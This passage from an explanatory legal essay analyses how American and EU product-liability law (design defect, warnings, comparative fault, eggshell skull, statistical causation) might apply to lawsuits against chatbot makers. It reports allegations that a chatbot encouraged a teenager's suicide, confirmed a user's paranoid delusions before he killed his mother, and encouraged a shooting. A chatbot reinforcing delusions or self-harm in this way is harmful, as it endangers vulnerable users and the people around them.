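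Under the risk-benefit test, harm to vulnerable users counts along with harm and benefit to everyone else, so a plaintiff's chances can depend on who else uses the product. In many other states, the plaintiff also has to identify a reasonable alternative design, as the 1998 products liability volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts recommends. In the invented example, a trusting user harmed by model B can easily point to model A, which is safer for everybody. A trusting user harmed by A could point to model C, which causes 3 harms per 1,000 conversations with trusting users, compared with 10 for A.

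However, C is more dangerous for careful users, and under the Restatement's commentary, an alternative is not enough if it would have protected the plaintiff but created other dangers at least as great. If a fifth of conversations involve trusting users, C causes more harm overall than A, and the argument probably fails. If half of them do, C causes less harm, and the argument may succeed. The same injury from the same model could therefore lead to different verdicts on two services with different shares of trusting users.

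A plaintiff can avoid this difficulty by proposing a change that affects only people in danger. Winters' proposal that ChatGPT end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help would have little effect on other users, as long as the system rarely mistook a safe conversation for a dangerous one.

Courts also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a ruling that treated a chatbot as a product for claims about its design, such as its defaults and missing safeguards, but not for claims about the ideas in particular messages. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to attribute the harm to the system's general behavior, even when the most shocking evidence is a single reply. Few courts have gone further. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed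 against another chatbot company, but Mondaq notes that the parties settled before the court decided whether the claims were right.

### Warnings and foreseeable misuse

A maker must also warn people about dangers it knew about or could have discovered from the scientific knowledge of the time. The plaintiff must show that an adequate warning would probably have prevented the harm. That can be hard to prove when the user was vulnerable, because someone in the middle of a delusion may not act on a warning. But a warning might also have reached other people, such as a teenager's parents.

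OpenAI's point that ChatGPT directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help could weaken the claim that the company failed to warn him, but it could strengthen the claim about design. If so many messages made no difference, his parents can argue that the system should have done something else. The Restatement's commentary, like the FDA's guidance on medical devices, puts redesign ahead of warnings. A maker that could reasonably have designed a danger out of its product can't escape liability by warning about it.

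*Foreseeable misuse* is use that goes against a maker's instructions but that the maker should have expected and designed for. For example, drivers break speed limits, so a carmaker has to consider what happens in a crash at an illegal speed. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was "so highly extraordinary" that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. To use this defence, OpenAI would have to show that it couldn't have expected a distressed teenager to break whatever rules Raine broke. His parents allege that the company's executives knew features that encouraged emotional attachment would endanger minors. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the award if the jury finds that the user was careless.

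Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the death, but there are exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that someone who negligently causes a mental condition is liable if the condition produces an uncontrollable impulse to die by suicide, but not if the person could have controlled the impulse. Under that rule, evidence that a user kept some control helps the company, while evidence that the chatbot had made the user severely ill helps the family. Other courts ask mainly whether the defendant could have foreseen the suicide or had a special duty to prevent it.

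### Taking the victim as found

In 1889, a boy in a Wisconsin classroom lightly kicked a classmate on the shin. The classmate had an earlier injury to the same leg and lost the use of it. The state's supreme court held in *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891) that the boy who kicked him was liable for all of the harm. Under this rule, which lawyers call the *eggshell skull rule*, a person who wrongfully injures someone has to pay for the actual damage, even if a sturdier victim would have suffered much less.

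The rule can apply to mental illness too. In *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), a 14-year-old girl was in a car accident but was not physically injured. She soon began to behave strangely, and doctors diagnosed schizophrenia. Her family argued that she had been predisposed to the illness and that the accident had triggered it. A federal appeals court ruled that the jury should have been allowed to accept this argument. It added that if she would probably have developed schizophrenia anyway, the jury could consider that when deciding how much the defendants owed.

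OpenAI's evidence about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts could therefore affect the case in three ways. If it persuades jurors that he would have died even without ChatGPT, his parents would lose. It might show that he was unusually vulnerable, but that would not excuse the company if a defect in its product contributed to his death. His parents could also use the evidence to argue that the danger was foreseeable, because he had told the chatbot about those thoughts. The law is unsettled on whether a company is considered to know what is in its chatbot's conversation history.

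The eggshell skull rule applies only after the plaintiff has established a wrong, and it determines how much the defendant owes. It doesn't make a product defective just because one person reacts badly to it. Courts apply a more demanding rule to rare reactions, which they developed largely for allergies. According to the Restatement's commentary, a maker generally has to warn about an ingredient only if a substantial number of people are allergic to it. There is no fixed number, and the more severe the reaction, the fewer people need to be allergic before a warning is required.

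Suppose a chatbot triggers a severe psychotic episode in one user in 100,000 and is safe for everyone else. The lawyers who asked for the San Francisco cases to be coordinated cited OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. With 700 million users, the chatbot would harm 7,000 people. A judge might consider the reaction too rare to require a warning based on its rate, but might decide otherwise based on its severity and the number of people harmed. The allergy cases don't settle this, because few products have had so many users.

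The two rules can have the odd effect of giving an unusually vulnerable person a stronger claim when the product also harms ordinary users. If a chatbot's defect causes mild distress in most users and a breakdown in one of them, that person can recover damages for the whole breakdown. If the chatbot distressed no one else, the same person might recover nothing, even though it caused an equally severe breakdown.

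The law on negligently caused emotional distress alone also favours ordinary users. California requires distress so serious that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with it. A user who became delusional but suffered no physical injury may struggle to meet this standard, which is one reason to bring a product liability claim and present a diagnosed illness as the injury.

### When the user is partly to blame

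*Comparative fault* is a legal rule that divides responsibility for an injury between the parties, often in percentages. California adopted it for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to defective products in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). If a jury values a user's injury at $1 million and assigns the user 60% of the fault, the user receives $400,000.

In Florida, the same user would get nothing. Since 2023, the state has denied compensation in most negligence cases to people who were more than half to blame for their own injuries. Winters lives in Florida but sued in California, so which state's rules apply could matter more than the exact percentages.

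Jurors judge a user's care against that of a reasonable person, and the user's vulnerability can change that standard. They compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, so a 16-year-old usually doesn't have to show an adult's judgement. Adults with a mental illness generally have to meet the ordinary standard when they injure someone else. Courts are more divided about whether to make allowances when these adults are injured themselves.

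A user who over-relies on a model isn't automatically at fault. The Restatement's commentary notes that people generally have no reason to expect a defect in a new product, and so little reason to look for one. A user who accepts a confident and plausible wrong answer may therefore have acted reasonably. OpenAI would point to its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which give users a reason to check. Fault may depend on whether the user could have spotted the particular error and on how the company advertised the product. A similar question is whether to judge over-reliance by what a model can do or by what its user could have known.

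### Two verdicts

Two verdicts about other technologies give some idea of how jurors would divide responsibility for a harm between a chatbot and its user, but no jury verdict in the coordinated ChatGPT cases shows this.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of suits claiming that social media had damaged young people's mental health. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. The companies pointed to her difficult home life. The jury found both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in her harm.

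The other case began in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing nearby, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. A federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible in August 2025.

| | Los Angeles, 2026 | Miami, 2025 |
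|---|---|---|
| Injured party | The user | Two bystanders |
| Responsibility | Meta 70%, YouTube 30% | Driver 67%, Tesla 33% |
| Compensation | $3 million | $129 million, with Tesla owing about $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $3 million | $200 million, all from Tesla |

The Los Angeles jury assigned all of the responsibility to the two companies and none to the user or her family. The Miami jury put twice as much on the driver as on Tesla. These divisions apply to the facts of each case, and they don't show that social media companies cause all of their users' harm or that Autopilot causes a third of its crashes. K.G.M. was a child when she started using the apps, and McGee was an adult who had looked away from the road.

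The percentages measure responsibility rather than causal contribution. If the plaintiffs in Miami were right, the crash needed both a distracted driver and a system that let him be distracted, so removing either one would have prevented it. In that case, the driver and Tesla each caused the whole crash, as model and user do when a harm needs both. Reconstructing the accident could not have produced the 33% figure, just as harm rates alone cannot divide a joint harm. Under the Restatement's volume on apportionment, jurors should consider the nature of each party's conduct, including how aware each was of the risk, and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm.

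The sums are even less informative about causation, because juries award *punitive damages* to punish and deter rather than to compensate. Punitive damages made up half of the Los Angeles award. In Miami they were almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation.

Google said it would appeal the Los Angeles verdict, which Meta also rejected. Tesla said it would appeal too, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the jury's decision. An appeal could succeed for reasons unrelated to the percentages of fault, such as a mistake about what evidence the jury should have heard.

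### People who never used the chatbot

Some of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern users who killed other people. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates sued. Her estate's suit, part of the San Francisco proceeding, alleges that Soelberg was already mentally unstable when he encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment" (Fortune, 2025). His estate's suit, in federal court, alleges that the chatbot confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and persuaded him that his mother was trying to kill him.

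OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because it largely overlapped with the first. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026 (Daily Journal, 2026). Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes Seeborg's reasons. Whether the model caused Adams' death by encouraging delusions and violence is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's death by encouraging delusions and self-harm. The company might also have known about one risk and not the other, which would affect its duty to warn. Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

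Soelberg's conduct could affect the two suits differently. In his estate's case, a jury that blamed him could reduce the award. His mother was not a user and had no part in the conversations, so there may be no fault of hers to deduct, but her son's share of the fault could still reduce what OpenAI owes in her case. If California's rules apply, each wrongdoer pays only its own share of damages for losses such as pain and grief, while the plaintiff can collect all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, from any one of them.

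A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University also involves a victim who took no part in the conversation with the chatbot. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

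If the judge accepts that argument, the case could end before anyone compares the chatbot's contribution with the gunman's, because a company that owed no duty has no share of the fault. The argument may be harder to make when the user is the one harmed, because a company can more easily foresee that someone who describes suicidal thoughts is in danger than that someone asking about firearms plans to murder strangers.

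### The EU's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It classifies software as a product, settling in the EU a question that American courts are still debating, and its recitals confirm that this includes AI systems. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the directive would not cover the harms alleged in Raine even if they had happened in Europe. A chatbot that a company substantially changes after that date may count as a new product.

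Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts have to consider several circumstances, including:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product
- the specific needs of the group of users the maker intends it for
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release.

The recitals set the standard as what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular person is. They also count misuse as foreseeable use if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children. A vulnerable user has a stronger claim if the product was meant for people like them. A companion app marketed to lonely people, for example, would have to be safe for them. The maker of a general chatbot could argue that it didn't design the product for people with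 psychosis, and a user with psychosis would reply that their use was foreseeable.

The directive allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. This would cover a diagnosed depressive or psychotic illness, but probably not emotional dependence or distress that falls short of a medical condition. Many outcomes in chatbot trials, such as wanting an AI's company more while liking it less, would not qualify by themselves.

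Courts can reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Anyone else's fault generally doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim, although the maker may be able to recover some of the money from that person. The Miami jury found the driver two-thirds responsible, so Tesla owed Benavides' family and Angulo only a third of their compensation. Under the directive, a maker liable for the same crash would owe them all of it. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so the total could still be far smaller than in the Miami case.

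Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to disprove whatever the court presumes. These rules could help chatbot users considerably, because companies hold most of the evidence about how their models behave. The rules leave open what "typically consistent" means for an illness such as depression, which has many causes and is common among people who don't use chatbots.

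### What an average effect proves about one person

American courts usually separate two questions: whether a product can cause a certain kind of harm (*general causation*) and whether it caused this plaintiff's harm (*specific causation*). A randomised trial can answer the first question but can't directly answer the second, because nobody can observe how the plaintiff would have fared without the product.

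The plaintiff must show a more than 50% probability that the defendant caused the harm. Some courts have turned this into a rule about statistics. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. A federal appeals court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk, but accepted that a smaller increase could be enough when combined with evidence about the particular plaintiff.

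The reasoning uses the attributable fraction, (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*₁, where *r*₁ is the share of people who become ill with the product and *r*₀ the share who become ill without it. If the risk doubles, the fraction is one half. The table shows this fraction for two groups from the invented trial of a chatbot and for the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which some people showed a possible sign of dependency.

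| Group | Rate with the chatbot | Rate in the comparison group | Minimum probability that the chatbot caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, invented trial | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Vulnerable users, invented trial | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Users of relationship-seeking versions, Kirk and colleagues | about 25% | about 21% | about 16% |

In the last row, the comparison group also used a chatbot, but one that avoided seeking a relationship. All three figures are calculated as if the person were typical of the group, and none accounts for sampling error.

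A vulnerable plaintiff in the invented trial would narrowly miss the standard of proof, which requires a probability above 50%. But the figures in the last column are minimums. In all three rows, the true probability could be as high as 100%, because the chatbot might also have prevented cases in other people, which would hide some of the cases it caused. In 1999, the epidemiologist Sander Greenland criticised courts' use of the doubling rule because it treats the attributable fraction as if it were the probability of causation. So even when the increase is less than double, the product may still be more likely than not to have caused the harm, but the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof, needs other evidence to show it.

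A trial that found no average effect on mental health wouldn't prove OpenAI's innocence either, because the average could hide harm to some users. But a plaintiff couldn't win with that result. Results broken down by users' vulnerability would be more useful to both sides, as the first two rows of the table show.

The comparison also has to match the alleged defect. Most experiments compare a chatbot with no chatbot, but a plaintiff who claims a defective design usually has to show that a safer design would have prevented the harm. The experiment by Kirk and colleagues comes closer because it compared versions of one model. For a claim about warnings, the relevant comparison is the same chatbot with and without an adequate warning.

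Chat logs give lawyers evidence about the individual user that people suing a drug company rarely have about a patient. The logs can show when a delusion first appeared, what the chatbot wrote next and whether the user then acted on its advice. An expert could also rerun the conversation with a safer reply, as SIM-VAIL did with simulated users, to see what the chatbot might have written. But the rerun wouldn't show what the person would have done. Logs also leave out anything the user didn't type, such as an argument at home or a missed dose of medication.

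Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a dispute over this kind of outside evidence in the next Los Angeles social media trials. The two sides disagree about whether jurors should hear of alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, which the companies could use to suggest another cause of the teenagers' problems. That argument would be good if the violence would have produced the same harm without social media, but poor if the violence had made the teenagers more susceptible, because a defendant is liable for the harm it causes even when the victim is unusually vulnerable. To decide which is the case, jurors would need evidence about how the two causes combine, not just a list of everything that went wrong in a teenager's life.

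In the same litigation, plaintiffs' lawyers asked a judge to combine two trials, and a lawyer for Meta objected that they were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. Combining trials does not change what the product did to each plaintiff, but jurors who hear several similar stories together may be more inclined to blame the product that the plaintiffs have in common, whereas a single story draws attention to the person.

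State governments can avoid much of this difficulty. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The suits cite dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions as examples of harm. But a state can generally win a case over misleading the public by showing that the company's claims were deceptive, without proving that the chatbot caused any particular person's illness.
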